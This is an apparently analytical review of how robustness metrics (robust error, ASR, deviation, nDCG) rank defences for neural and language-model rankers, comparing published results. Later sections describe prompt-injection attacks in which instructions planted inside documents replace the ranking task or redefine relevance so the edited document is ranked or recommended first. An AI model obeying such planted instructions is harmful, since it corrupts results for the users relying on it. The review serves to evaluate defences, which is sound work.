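If a classifier gets 10 of 100 inputs wrong and an attacker could flip 25 of the others, its natural error is 10%, its boundary error is 25%, and its robust error is the sum, 35%. Zhang and colleagues also show that lowering natural error can raise boundary error. In their example, the true label alternates along a line, and the attacker can move any point far enough to reach the other label. A classifier that labels every clean point correctly has a natural error of 0% and a boundary error of 100%, so its robust error is 100%. One that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and a boundary error of 0%, so its robust error is only 50%.

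The 2023 ranking paper compares the position the model gives a document with its true position. The natural ranking error is the share of documents in the wrong position. The decision boundary for each document lies one place above its true position. The boundary ranking error is the share of documents that are in the right position but that some permitted edit could raise, apart from a special rule for the ends of the list. Zhang and colleagues define robust error independently and show that it equals the sum of the natural and boundary errors. The ranking paper instead defines robust ranking error as that sum, so its equation is true by definition.

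A ranker has perturbation invariance if no permitted edit changes the order. The paper uses this idea to limit the boundary error:

$$\text{boundary ranking error} \le \text{share of documents whose position a permitted edit can change}$$

This is true because an edit that raises a document changes its position. The published proof, however, wrongly treats every change in a document's position as crossing or touching the boundary. Suppose a document belongs in fifth place, which puts its boundary at fourth, but the model ranks it ninth. An edit that lifts it to seventh changes its position without reaching the boundary. The bound still holds because the boundary error counts only correctly placed documents, and these can't cross the boundary without changing position.

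The paper also argues that the bound is tight because the gap between its two sides is at most the natural error. This argument uses the same false step, but the claim holds if we consider only edits that raise documents. Even then, the claim is useful only when the natural error is small.

### Does the decomposition fit MRR and nDCG?

In a list of 100 passages with one labelled as relevant, the natural ranking error is usually large, because the other 99 have no true position. Suppose we assign them a random true order. A ranker that puts the relevant passage first has perfect MRR and nDCG, but on average only one of the other 99 passages will match its assigned position, so the natural error is about 98%. The boundary error can then be at most about 2%, while the share of documents that an edit can move can be as high as 100%.

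In the ten-document example, the natural error ranges from 0.2 to 1.0, depending on the order within the group of eight irrelevant documents and within the group of two relevant ones, but nDCG@5 is always 0.624. The next table uses the order with the lowest natural error. It assumes that the three systems are pointwise, that the attacker can make only the edits in the example, and that the tester applies them one at a time.

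| System | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust ranking error | Loss in nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.317 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

X is the best system by robust ranking error, although it is the only one that loses accuracy. The boundary error counts how many documents an edit can raise, whether by one place or nine, so it is closely related to the any-rise rate and has the same weakness.

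Training for perturbation invariance pulls the clean and attacked outputs together even when the clean output is wrong, as *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out for classifiers. The 2023 method guards against this by training on a weighted sum of two losses. One compares the ranking with the relevance labels, and the other compares the clean list with the attacked list.

The second loss differs from the quantity in the theorem. The paper calls its bound differentiable, meaning that training can reduce it by small adjustments to the model, but a count of changed positions moves in jumps. The training loss replaces that count with a smooth comparison of the lists, and the worst permitted edit with one that an attack found. Good experimental results would be evidence for this loss, not for the decomposition.

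For nDCG, a simpler decomposition needs no true positions:

$$1 - \text{robust nDCG} = (1 - \text{clean nDCG}) + (\text{clean nDCG} - \text{robust nDCG})$$

At K = 5, this gives 0.376 + 0.317 = 0.693 for X and 0.376 + 0 = 0.376 for Y and Z. The formula from Wang and colleagues, which uses no labels, gives an upper bound on the second term of 0.463 for X and 0 for Y and Z. This bound puts the three systems in the same order as their actual losses, but the number of documents that an edit can move does not.

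## When do the metrics put defences in a different order?

CertDR, the smoothing defence based on synonyms, makes it harder for edited documents to rise on a BERT ranker. But when the same ranker is under attack, it is less accurate with CertDR than with no defence. Finding such reversals requires applying several metrics to the same attacked lists. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (December 2023) reports a large experiment that does this. Its rankers are now old, but the reasons for its reversals also apply to newer rankers.

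### The 2023 comparison

The researchers sampled 1,000 MS MARCO queries and had each ranker reorder 100 passages per query. They edited nine of each query's passages, one from each block of ten between positions 11 and 100, by replacing words with synonyms. Three of the rankers were neural: ConvKNRM, BERT and PROP, a model pre-trained for search. They tested the fourth, BM25, on edits designed to fool BERT, which was probably an easier test.

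The researchers prepared each neural ranker in seven ways:

- Standard training has no defence.
- Data augmentation adds two copies of each document, with random synonyms.
- CertDR averages the scores of many random copies of a document.
- Adversarial training adds documents edited by the attack.
- Perturbation-invariant training, the paper's own method, penalises differences between the ranker's output on clean and attacked lists. The KL version compares the scores, the ListNet version compares the probabilities of whole orderings, and the ListMLE version makes the original order more probable under the attacked scores.

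In the table, ASR is the share of edited passages that rose in the ranking by any amount. Deviation is the location square deviation discussed earlier, and a lower value means a more consistent list. The relative drops are calculated from the two MRR@10 columns.

| Ranker | Training | Clean MRR@10 | Clean MRR@100 | Robust MRR@10 | Robust MRR@100 | Relative drop, MRR@10 | ASR | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
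| BM25 | – | 0.1874 | 0.1985 | 0.1624 | 0.1736 | 13.3% | 56.4% | 15.3% |
| ConvKNRM | No defence | 0.2461 | 0.2592 | 0.1692 | 0.1741 | 31.2% | 95.1% | 33.2% |
| ConvKNRM | Data augmentation | 0.2298 | 0.2378 | 0.1786 | 0.1829 | 22.3% | 71.2% | 23.6% |
| ConvKNRM | CertDR | 0.1816 | 0.1935 | 0.1592 | 0.1632 | 12.3% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| ConvKNRM | Adversarial | 0.2316 | 0.2410 | 0.1896 | 0.1953 | 18.1% | 61.3% | 17.6% |
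| ConvKNRM | Invariant, KL | 0.2498 | 0.2603 | 0.2008 | 0.2073 | 19.6% | 51.1% | 12.6% |
| ConvKNRM | Invariant, ListNet | 0.2513 | 0.2621 | 0.2035 | 0.2009 | 19.0% | 48.3% | 11.5% |
| ConvKNRM | Invariant, ListMLE | 0.2534 | 0.2645 | 0.2018 | 0.2091 | 20.4% | 49.2% | 11.9% |
| BERT | No defence | 0.3831 | 0.3923 | 0.3225 | 0.3286 | 15.8% | 92.1% | 32.3% |
| BERT | Data augmentation | 0.3705 | 0.3810 | 0.3315 | 0.3423 | 10.5% | 63.2% | 18.9% |
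| BERT | CertDR | 0.3202 | 0.3311 | 0.3026 | 0.3140 | 5.5% | 56.9% | 16.3% |
| BERT | Adversarial | 0.3743 | 0.3865 | 0.3451 | 0.3508 | 7.8% | 55.1% | 15.6% |
| BERT | Invariant, KL | 0.3860 | 0.3948 | 0.3686 | 0.3761 | 4.5% | 41.2% | 9.4% |
| BERT | Invariant, ListNet | 0.3892 | 0.3981 | 0.3728 | 0.3802 | 4.2% | 36.1% | 7.2% |
| BERT | Invariant, ListMLE | 0.3910 | 0.4002 | 0.3705 | 0.3785 | 5.2% | 38.3% | 7.9% |
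| PROP | No defence | 0.3902 | 0.4061 | 0.3352 | 0.3478 | 14.1% | 90.3% | 30.9% |
| PROP | Data augmentation | 0.3783 | 0.3930 | 0.3418 | 0.3538 | 9.6% | 60.4% | 16.8% |
| PROP | CertDR | 0.3351 | 0.3489 | 0.3199 | 0.3220 | 4.5% | 52.8% | 13.4% |
| PROP | Adversarial | 0.3819 | 0.4002 | 0.3532 | 0.3611 | 7.5% | 51.2% | 12.8% |
| PROP | Invariant, KL | 0.3943 | 0.4063 | 0.3749 | 0.3853 | 4.9% | 39.4% | 8.2% |
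| PROP | Invariant, ListNet | 0.3971 | 0.4121 | 0.3794 | 0.3890 | 4.5% | 35.0% | 6.2% |
| PROP | Invariant, ListMLE | 0.3992 | 0.4148 | 0.3767 | 0.3864 | 5.6% | 37.8% | 7.8% |

### Which defences swap places?

The next table ranks the seven versions of BERT by each metric, with 1 as the best.

| Training of BERT | Clean MRR@10 | Robust MRR@10 | Relative drop | ASR | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
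| No defence | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Data augmentation | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| CertDR | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Adversarial | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Invariant, KL | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Invariant, ListNet | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invariant, ListMLE | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The seven versions form 21 pairs, and ASR and deviation put all 21 in the same order. Robust MRR@10 and ASR give different orders for two pairs, because CertDR has the lowest robust MRR@10 but a lower ASR than both data augmentation and no defence.

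The relative drop and robust MRR@10 put four pairs of defences in opposite orders. CertDR loses less of its clean score than adversarial training (5.5% against 7.8%), but adversarial training has the higher robust MRR@10 (0.3451 against 0.3026). The order also reverses for CertDR and data augmentation, CertDR and no defence, and the KL version and ListMLE. Clean MRR@10 and the relative drop produce the most reversals, with seven pairs.

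Absolute and relative drops can also rank defences differently. CertDR's score falls by 0.0176 and the ListMLE version's by 0.0205, so CertDR has the smaller absolute drop. But the ListMLE version starts from a higher score, so its relative drop is smaller, at 5.2%.

Clean MRR@10, robust MRR@10, ASR and deviation each rank the defences in the same order on ConvKNRM and PROP as on BERT. Only the order by relative drop changes between rankers. On ConvKNRM, CertDR and adversarial training have smaller relative drops than all three versions of perturbation-invariant training, although their MRR@10 is lower both before and after the attack.

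### Where the metrics agree

Perturbation-invariant training does best by nearly every measure. On all three neural rankers, each of its versions beats the other four methods in all six columns of the published results. For BERT, the ListNet version has a robust MRR@10 of 0.3728, compared with 0.3451 for adversarial training. It also has a lower ASR (36.1% versus 55.1%), less than half the deviation and a higher clean MRR@10.

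The gains on clean lists are mostly small. The KL version improves on undefended BERT by only 0.0029, which the paper doesn't mark as significant. The method also had the advantage of being trained on the same type of attack used in the test. The researchers didn't test it against inserted sentences, for example, and protection against one attack often doesn't carry over to another.

On BERT, the ListMLE version has the higher MRR@10 on clean lists (0.3910 against 0.3892), but the ListNet version has the higher MRR@10 on attacked lists (0.3728 against 0.3705). The order also changes this way on ConvKNRM and PROP, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the gaps are tiny, and the paper tests significance only against the best of the other methods. Over 1,000 queries, a gap of 0.0023 could come from about five queries on which one version puts the relevant passage first and the other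 puts it second.

Tuning could also account for the swap. Each version weights the losses on clean and attacked lists equally. In the paper's tests, putting much more weight on the clean loss raised clean accuracy slightly and lowered robustness considerably. A slightly different weight might therefore give ListNet clean accuracy and robustness similar to ListMLE's. Taking the published scores at face value, ListMLE is more accurate until about 44% of queries are attacked, and ListNet is more accurate above that.

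### Which numbers are safe to compare?

CertDR's ASR isn't comparable with the other values in its column because it is the conditional success rate described earlier, which covers only certified lists. In the 2022 experiments by Wu and colleagues, CertDR certified 15% of BERT's passage lists for the top five. If the share was similar here, a conditional rate of 56.9% could mean an overall rate anywhere from 8.5% to 93.5%. CertDR might therefore do no better than the undefended ranker, whose rate is 92.1%.

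The 2022 paper makes the same comparison and reports 91.4% for undefended BERT on passages, 64.6% for data augmentation and 57.4% for CertDR, all close to the 2023 figures. Since both papers use a conditional rate for CertDR, their agreement doesn't independently confirm that CertDR stops more attacks than data augmentation. The deviation figures are better evidence because the 2023 paper states no such condition for them. They are 16.3% for CertDR, 18.9% for data augmentation and 32.3% for no defence.

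The same paper leaves CertDR out of its plots of accuracy against robustness, saying that it does worse than the other existing defences on both. CertDR does do worse than them on robust MRR, but it has a lower deviation than data augmentation on all three rankers.

For ConvKNRM with ListNet, robust MRR@100 (0.2009) is lower than robust MRR@10 (0.2035). This is impossible on the same lists, because MRR@100 counts everything that MRR@10 counts. In the other ConvKNRM rows, robust MRR@100 is between 0.004 and 0.007 higher than robust MRR@10. The KL version's apparent overtaking of ListNet when K rises from 10 to 100 is therefore not evidence that K matters.

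The MRR@100 columns may contain other errors. On a pointwise ranker, nine edits can lower the reciprocal rank of a relevant passage ranked below the top ten by at most 45%, which happens when it moves from position 11 to 20. The difference between MRR@100 and MRR@10 should therefore shrink by no more than about half, unless the attacker edited many relevant passages. For PROP with CertDR, it shrinks by about 85%, from 0.0138 to 0.0021. At least one of the four scores is probably wrong, unless the clean and attacked scores cover different queries, so comparisons at K = 10 are safer.

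### Do newer tests show reversals?

*RobustMask* (Liu et al., December 2025) reports clean accuracy and attack success for several defences of a BERT ranker on TREC 2019 queries. Two of the defences use adversarial training, one with PGD and one on documents edited by the PAT attack. The percentages beside RobustMask are the shares of words hidden. A semantic collision is inserted text that a ranker treats as relevant but people wouldn't.

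The attack columns give success rates at the top 10, then at the top 20, and lower is better. A dash means the paper's tables give no clean score.

| Defence | Clean MRR@10 | Clean nDCG@10 | Keyword stuffing | Semantic collision | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 71.0 | 92.9% / 95.2% | 51.2% / 70.7% | 29.3% / 24.4% | 78.6% / 85.7% |
| PGD | 82.6 | 66.8 | 73.8% / 88.1% | 75.6% / 68.3% | 31.7% / 22.0% | 38.1% / 64.3% |
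| Trained on PAT edits | – | – | 57.1% / 71.4% | 43.9% / 51.2% | 26.8% / 17.7% | 31.0% / 50.0% |
| RobustMask, 30% | 84.5 | 71.7 | 64.3% / 81.0% | 31.7% / 43.9% | 12.2% / 9.8% | 38.1% / 28.6% |
| RobustMask, 60% | 83.6 | 71.5 | 33.3% / 57.1% | 22.0% / 41.5% | 14.6% / 26.8% | 33.3% / 23.8% |
| RobustMask, 90% | – | – | 11.9% / 38.1% | 9.8% / 26.8% | 9.8% / 24.4% | 23.8% / 21.4% |

For keyword stuffing, the top-10 and top-20 cut-offs put all six rows in the same order. For PRADA, the order changes. At the top 10, the attack's success rate is 31.0% against training on PAT edits and 38.1% against RobustMask with 30% of words hidden. At the top 20, the rates are 50.0% and 28.6%, so RobustMask is the better defence. For PAT, hiding 60% of the words halves the success rate at the top 10 but slightly raises it at the top 20.

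The captions don't state exactly what counts as success. If it meant that the edited document ended up in the top K, the rate at the top 20 couldn't be lower than the rate at the top 10, because every document in the top 10 is also in the top 20. But in several cases the table shows a lower rate at the top 20. Perhaps success meant that the document just below position K overtook the one at K, which is the condition used in the paper's certificate. The two rates would then come from attacks on different documents.

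The samples are also very small. Almost all the percentages are consistent with 41 or 42 attempts, or about one per query. For PRADA at the top 10, the gap between 31.0% and 38.1% is the difference between 13 and 16 successes. At the top 20, the gap is between 21 and 12 successes, which is harder to attribute to chance but still based on few queries.

Even the effect on clean accuracy depends on the metric. Compared with an unmasked version of the same ranker, hiding 30% of the words lowers MRR@10 from 85.7 to 84.5 but raises nDCG@10 from 71.2 to 71.7. There are only 43 labelled queries, so the fall in MRR could come from a single query whose first relevant passage moved from first to second place.

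Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is a weaker defence than RobustMask. But at 30% masking, training on PAT edits stops keyword stuffing more often than RobustMask does, at both cut-offs. The paper reports no MRR or nDCG on attacked lists, so we can't tell whether stopping more attacks gives users better results.

The metrics agree more closely in the results of Tamber and colleagues, given earlier. Combined training improves clean nDCG@10 on both the retriever and the reranker and does not raise the success rate of any attack. But the metrics can still put two defences in a different order. Combined training gives the reranker slightly higher clean accuracy than training on character and word edits does, but less resistance to those edits.

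Training the retriever on gradient-guided swaps lowered the ordinary training loss on unattacked held-out examples from 0.879 to 0.877, an improvement, but also lowered clean nDCG@10 from 57.0 to 56.8. Both changes are too small to matter much, but they show that a lower loss can't replace a test of ranking quality.

Tamber and colleagues found a larger reversal when they used their defended reward models to train chatbots. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training. The chatbot learns to get high scores, so it can exploit the reward model's weaknesses as an attacker would. With strong combined training, the reward model had a higher clean loss than the undefended one. Yet a language-model judge preferred the chatbot trained with the defended model, by 46.5% to 42.5% in one setting and 45.8% to 38.9% in another, with the rest tied. A defence that looks worse on clean inputs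 can therefore work better when something tries to exploit the model.

Two other recent studies add little evidence either way. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) trained a dense retriever on 7,000 documents made by its own attack. The share of attacks that reached first place fell by an average of 7.9%, and average nDCG@10 rose by 0.002. The two metrics agree, but the protection is weak, since a success rate of 80% would fall only to about 74%.

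*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) also edits nine documents per list. It finds that adversarial training improves robustness at every model size and amount of training data tested. It measures robustness with contrastive entropy, a loss that falls as the relevant document's score rises above the others. This loss can change while the ranking stays the same, so MRR and ASR may not improve as consistently.

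### What causes the reversals?

Some reversals come from differences in clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues also note that nDCG@10 under attack mixes ranking quality with resistance, but we can separate the two. Let c be the share of clean accuracy that a defence costs, d the relative drop of the defended ranker under attack, and d₀ the relative drop of the undefended one. The defence improves robust accuracy only if

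$$(1-c)(1-d) > 1-d_0$$

For BERT in the 2023 test, 1 − d₀ is 0.842. CertDR lowers clean MRR@10 by 16.4%, and the attack then removes 5.5% of what remains, so the left side is 0.836 × 0.945 = 0.790, which is too low. Adversarial training lowers clean MRR@10 by only 2.3%, and the attack then removes 7.8% of what remains, which gives 0.977 × 0.922 = 0.901. CertDR loses a smaller share under attack, but its clean score falls too far for the left side to reach 0.842.

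The reversal may not hold for every implementation of CertDR. In the RobustMask experiments, CertDR reduced clean MRR@10 on MS MARCO by only 7.0%. With that reduction and the same 5.5% drop under attack, the left side would be 0.879, and CertDR would beat the undefended model on robust accuracy too.

The order can also reverse when passages move without affecting any relevant passage. On undefended BERT, 92.1% of edited passages rise, or about eight of the nine in each list, but MRR@10 falls by only 15.8%. On ConvKNRM defended with the ListNet version, 48.3% rise, yet MRR@10 falls by 19.0%. The defended ConvKNRM is therefore far more robust than undefended BERT by ASR, but less robust by relative drop in MRR@10. Many of the rises on BERT probably happened below position ten, or above it without passing the relevant passage, but we would need results for individual queries to know how many.

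The order can also reverse when one defence allows many small rises and another allows a few large ones, as in the ten-document example. None of these studies shows a clear case among defences. In the 2023 test, ASR and deviation put every pair of defences in the same order for each neural ranker. The nearest measured case is the earlier comparison of attacks on monoT5, where PRADA raised more documents than the one-word attack but moved them slightly less far on average.

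Metrics are more likely to put defences in a different order when they use different success conditions. In the RobustMask results, defences change places between the top 10 and the top 20. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) studied inserted text and found that every model had at least one attack set-up that succeeded over 20% of the time under strict criteria and over 70% under relaxed ones. If attack success rates differ widely between defences under one condition but are similar under the other, a little noise can reverse the order under the second.

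Gradient-guided and language-model swaps both have 100% success rates on Tamber and colleagues' retrievers, so success rate cannot separate the defences. Clean nDCG@10 and step counts still do, but they put different defences first. Training with PGD gives the highest clean nDCG@10, while combined training makes both attacks take the most steps.

When Liu and colleagues applied RobustMask to BGE, a dense retriever, and hid 90% of the words, all four attacks had a success rate of 0% at the top 10, the best possible result by ASR. But only about six words of a typical 58-word passage remain visible. The paper's tables give no clean accuracy for this version, so they don't show whether it ranks well or resists attacks mainly because it has so little text to rank by.

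## Does a high attack success rate mean worse results from language-model rankers?

A high attack success rate usually means worse results, as long as the success rate and ranking quality are measured with the same ranking method and dataset. The best evidence comes from attacks that plant text in a document instructing the language model to rank it first. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates above 99% for several models. In February 2026, Yin and colleagues repeated these experiments and extended the test of ranking quality from two models to 15, so the two metrics can be compared model by model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

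### One attack, two tests

The planted instructions come in two types. One gives the ranker a different task, which the edited document is sure to win. The other keeps the task but redefines relevance to favour the edited document. Yin and colleagues placed each type at the start or the end of the document, which makes four versions of the attack.

Their first test measures ASR on small sets of documents. A pairwise ranker gets two documents with different relevance labels, and a setwise or listwise ranker gets four. The ranker first judges the unedited set. The researchers then plant the instruction in a document that the ranker didn't choose and run the ranker again. The attack succeeds if the ranker now picks the edited document or, for a listwise ranker, puts it at the top. They ran 4,096 trials for each combination of model, ranking method, attack and dataset.

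The second test measures nDCG@10 after a setwise ranker reorders BM25's top 100 candidates, comparing four documents at a time. The researchers inserted the instruction in every candidate labelled 0 and left the relevant ones unchanged.

The first test counts all successes equally, although their effects on ranking quality can differ greatly. Suppose a ranker correctly orders four documents with grades 3, 2, 1 and 0. If an edit moves the grade-2 document to first place, nDCG over the four falls by 0.08. If it moves the grade-0 document there, nDCG falls by 0.30. A success can also improve the ranking. When the ranker has preferred the worse of two documents, the attack edits the better one, and a success corrects the ranker's mistake.

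### How much ranking quality do the models lose?

The repeated tests of attack success rate mostly agree with the originals. On the TREC-DL 2019 web-search queries, the average difference was about 2 percentage points for pairwise rankers and 3 to 6 for setwise rankers. The difference was much larger for some small models. For Qwen3-8B as a setwise ranker, the attack that redefines relevance succeeded 61.7% of the time in the original test and 83.8% in the repeat.

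Averaged over 15 models and the four versions of the attack, nDCG@10 fell from 0.6584 to 0.2947, a 55% drop. This average includes two Flan-T5 models and Gemma-3-1B, whose scores did not fall, although the paper describes Gemma-3-1B as excluded. For the other 12 models, the average fell from 0.691 to 0.235, a 66% drop.

BM25's original order scored 0.5058. When the 12 models reranked it under attack, they scored lower in 47 of 48 runs.

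The next table covers the eight models for which the paper gives ASR for all four versions of the attack. ASR and attacked nDCG are averages over those versions, and a negative loss means that nDCG rose under attack.

| Model | Setwise ASR | Clean nDCG@10 | Attacked nDCG@10 | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 3.5% | 0.660 | 0.670 | −0.010 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.3% | 0.695 | 0.700 | −0.005 |
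| Gemma-3-1B | 4.3% | 0.233 | 0.234 | −0.002 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.4% | 0.673 | 0.406 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.0% | 0.550 | 0.249 | 0.301 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61.8% | 0.622 | 0.299 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 92.6% | 0.737 | 0.149 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.8% | 0.716 | 0.244 | 0.472 |

Attack success rate and the loss in ranking quality mostly rise together. Even a moderate success rate goes with a large loss, probably because a relevant document has to win several comparisons to reach the top ten. If it had an independent 50% chance of winning each comparison, it would win three in a row only 12.5% of the time.

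Attack success rate (ASR) is less informative when it is close to 100%. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B have almost the same ASR, but Qwen3-30B-A3B loses 0.116 more nDCG. When the attack that redefines relevance is placed at the front of the document, Qwen3-32B has a higher ASR than Qwen3-30B-A3B (99.3% versus 95.6%) but loses less nDCG (0.484 versus 0.640).

Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks generally harm larger and more capable models more, although they harm Qwen3-14B more than Qwen3-32B. Qian and colleagues had found the opposite in a test on real web pages with only ten queries. The attack moved pages by an average of up to 4.7 places with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with up to 2.3 places with a 70-billion-parameter one.

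A model that ranks clean inputs more accurately may still be the worse choice. Qwen3-14B has the highest clean nDCG of the 15 models, 0.746, but its nDCG falls to 0.193 under attack. Flan-T5-XL would give better average results if more than about 9% of queries faced this attack.

### Two ways to lose nothing

Gemma-3-1B and Flan-T5-XL have the same setwise ASR and neither loses any nDCG, so they look equally robust by these two metrics. But Gemma-3-1B ranks poorly even without an attack, with a clean score of 0.233, less than half of BM25's. Yin and colleagues attribute this to its failure to produce valid output.

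Attacked nDCG alone wouldn't show the problem either. Gemma-3-12B scores 0.724 on clean inputs but 0.161 under attack, below Gemma-3-1B's 0.234.

Flan-T5's resistance is more interesting because its clean rankings are good. Yin and colleagues suggest that its encoder, which reads the whole input in both directions, may make it less biased towards instructions near the end, and that its pre-training on filling gaps in text may help it detect passages that don't belong. Both explanations are plausible, but Flan-T5 also differs from the other models in its training data and age. Isolating the encoder's effect would require training two otherwise similar models, one with an encoder and one without.

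Flan-T5-Large improved from 0.660 to 0.685 in one version of the attack, possibly because only non-relevant documents contain the planted text. A ranker that does not follow the instruction but scores documents with such text lower would move non-relevant documents down the ranking, which improves the results. A control run could test this by planting the instruction in relevant documents too, or by putting harmless text of the same length in the non-relevant ones.

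### When ASR and nDCG come from different ranking methods

Of the two smallest Qwen3 models, the one with the higher ASR seems to lose less nDCG. Averaged over pairwise, setwise and listwise ranking, ASR is 50.0% for the 0.6B model and 43.5% for the 1.7B model. The nDCG loss is 0.301 for the 0.6B model and 0.323 for the 1.7B model.

However, the nDCG test used only setwise ranking, where the ASR is 53.0% for the 0.6B model and 61.8% for the 1.7B model. With setwise ranking, then, the 1.7B model is more vulnerable by both metrics. The overall average ASR didn't show this because the 0.6B model is extremely vulnerable as a pairwise ranker, with an ASR of 75% to 100%.

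The agreement also holds for each type of instruction:

| Type of instruction | Model | Setwise ASR | Absolute loss in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the task | Qwen3-0.6B | 79.2% | 0.413 |
| Replaces the task | Qwen3-1.7B | 64.3% | 0.386 |
| Redefines relevance | Qwen3-0.6B | 26.9% | 0.189 |
| Redefines relevance | Qwen3-1.7B | 59.2% | 0.260 |

The 0.6B model is still not the better choice, because the 1.7B model has a higher nDCG under attack (0.299 against 0.249) and a slightly smaller relative drop (52% against 55%).

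### What counts as an attempt when the output is invalid?

A language-model ranker may return something that the program can't read as a choice or a ranking. Yin and colleagues divide successes by the number of valid outputs, so the denominator differs from model to model. The table shows the effect for listwise rankers on TREC-DL 2019 when the attack is the instruction that replaces the task. In the last two columns, the denominator is all 4,096 trials, with invalid outputs counted as failures in the first and as successes in the second.

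| Model | Successes / valid outputs | ASR, valid outputs only | Invalid = failure | Invalid = success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1,703 / 4,007 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,665 / 3,031 | 54.9% | 40.6% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,595 / 2,919 | 54.6% | 38.9% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1,413 / 3,502 | 40.3% | 34.5% | 49.0% |

Qwen3-32B is clearly more vulnerable than Qwen3-14B by the published rate, but the attack succeeded slightly more often on Qwen3-14B in absolute numbers. How to count unreadable answers depends on what the search system does with them. If it falls back on the first-stage order, the attacker gains nothing. If it shows an error or drops the results, the attacker has caused damage without promoting anything.

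Invalid outputs were a bigger problem in the original study. For Gemma-3-27B in the same setting, Qian and colleagues report 243 successes out of 256 valid outputs, while most other models have about 4,000 valid outputs. Yin and colleagues traced invalid outputs to an error in the original listwise instruction. After consulting Qian and colleagues, they corrected it and got 3,541 successes out of 3,815. The success rates are similar, 94.9% and 92.8%, but the second is based on about 15 times as many outputs.

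Flan-T5 never produced a valid listwise ranking, even without an attack. The paper reports its listwise attack success rate as 0.00%, but the rate is undefined when there are no valid outputs, so it is not evidence of robustness. The published mean for Flan-T5 excludes listwise results, while the means for the other models include them. The published means are 3.2% for Flan-T5-Large and 50.0% for Qwen3-0.6B. On pairwise and setwise ranking alone, they are 3.2% and 70.2%, so the published comparison understates Flan-T5's advantage.

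### Why does DBpedia have a higher ASR but a smaller loss?

Yin and colleagues also tested the models on specialised collections. DBpedia, a collection for finding entities such as people and places, had a higher ASR than TREC-DL 2019 but a smaller nDCG loss. They attribute this to more capable models suffering steeper declines. But they compared the same models on both datasets, so differences between models can't explain why the results differ between datasets.

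The explanation makes more sense if it refers to how well a model ranks each dataset before the attack. If clean scores are lower on DBpedia, the smaller loss there may just reflect a lower starting point. Comparing the drops as a percentage of the clean score would test this.

The two tests also use different mixtures of documents. The ASR test uses small sets with a spread of relevance labels, while the nDCG test uses the 100 candidates that BM25 retrieves. The loss in nDCG therefore depends on how many of those candidates are relevant and how high the ranker placed them before the attack, and ASR on the balanced sets doesn't measure either.

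The researchers attribute DBpedia's high ASR partly to its short documents, where an instruction takes up more of the text. But DBpedia's documents are only slightly shorter than MS MARCO's passages, averaging 49.7 words against 56.0, so a 50-word instruction would make up about 50% of the combined text in DBpedia and 47% in MS MARCO. Inserting the same instruction into shortened and lengthened versions of the same documents would better test whether length matters.

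Models with a higher ASR on TREC-DL also tended to have a higher ASR on the specialised collections, with a correlation of 0.97. ASR can therefore help identify vulnerable models, even though it doesn't predict which dataset will have the larger loss.

### Would anyone edit every non-relevant document?

Yin and colleagues doubt that the nDCG test is realistic. The attacker would have to know which of the 100 candidates are non-relevant and be able to edit all of them. A typical site owner or seller controls only a few, and may want to promote a relevant page.

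Even if it always works, a single edit can lower nDCG@10 by at most 0.404, the limit calculated earlier, as long as the other documents keep their order. The 12 vulnerable models lost more than that, 0.456 on average, when every non-relevant document carried an instruction.

The same team's follow-up, *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested a single edited product. A retriever passed ten products to a listwise reranker, which passed its top five to a language model that recommended three. Before the attack, the product ranked tenth after reranking. When the edited product skipped retrieval, as in earlier studies, a planted instruction got it recommended in 41.0% of cases with BM25 and 46.0% with a dense retriever. When it had to pass through retrieval first, the rates fell to 12.0% and 17.5%.

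Much of the drop in success rate happened at retrieval. The inserted text weakened the product's match with the query, and the product stayed in the top ten only 50.5% of the time with BM25 and 68.0% with the dense retriever. But realistic testing doesn't always lower the success rate. One attack used persuasive text that repeated the query, and its success rate rose from 54.5% to 59.0% with the dense retriever.

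Some of the edited products were exactly what the shopper asked for, so the follow-up reports changes in nDCG@5 separately for each relevance label. In a single average, gains from promoting good products could cancel out losses from promoting bad ones.

### Do tests of defences in 2026 use both metrics?

No 2026 study seems to have measured both ASR and nDCG on the attacked lists when testing defences of language-model rerankers against planted instructions. The closest is *Ranked by Position*, in which the attacker changes only the order of the candidates. To promote an irrelevant item, the attacker tries 50 orders and keeps the one that ranks it highest. The success measure, promo@5, is the share of such items that rank outside the top five on average but enter it in at least one of the 50 orders. The table gives results for film recommendations, with nDCG measured without an attack.

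| Ranker | Clean nDCG@10 | promo@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary left-to-right listwise model | 0.829 | 12.0% |
| T5 encoder | 0.876 | 5.7% |
| Listwise model built to ignore input order | 0.784 | 0.0% |
| Pointwise model | 0.763 | 0.0% |

The T5 encoder is better than the ordinary model on both metrics, though it was also trained with a different loss. The two models that fully resist the attack have the lowest nDCG. Training the ordinary model to give similar scores whatever the input order may lose less ranking quality, and it cut promo@5 to 0.7%. On book recommendations, promo@5 was still 6.7% after this training, down from 48.0%, but the model kept more ranking quality than the design that ignores order.

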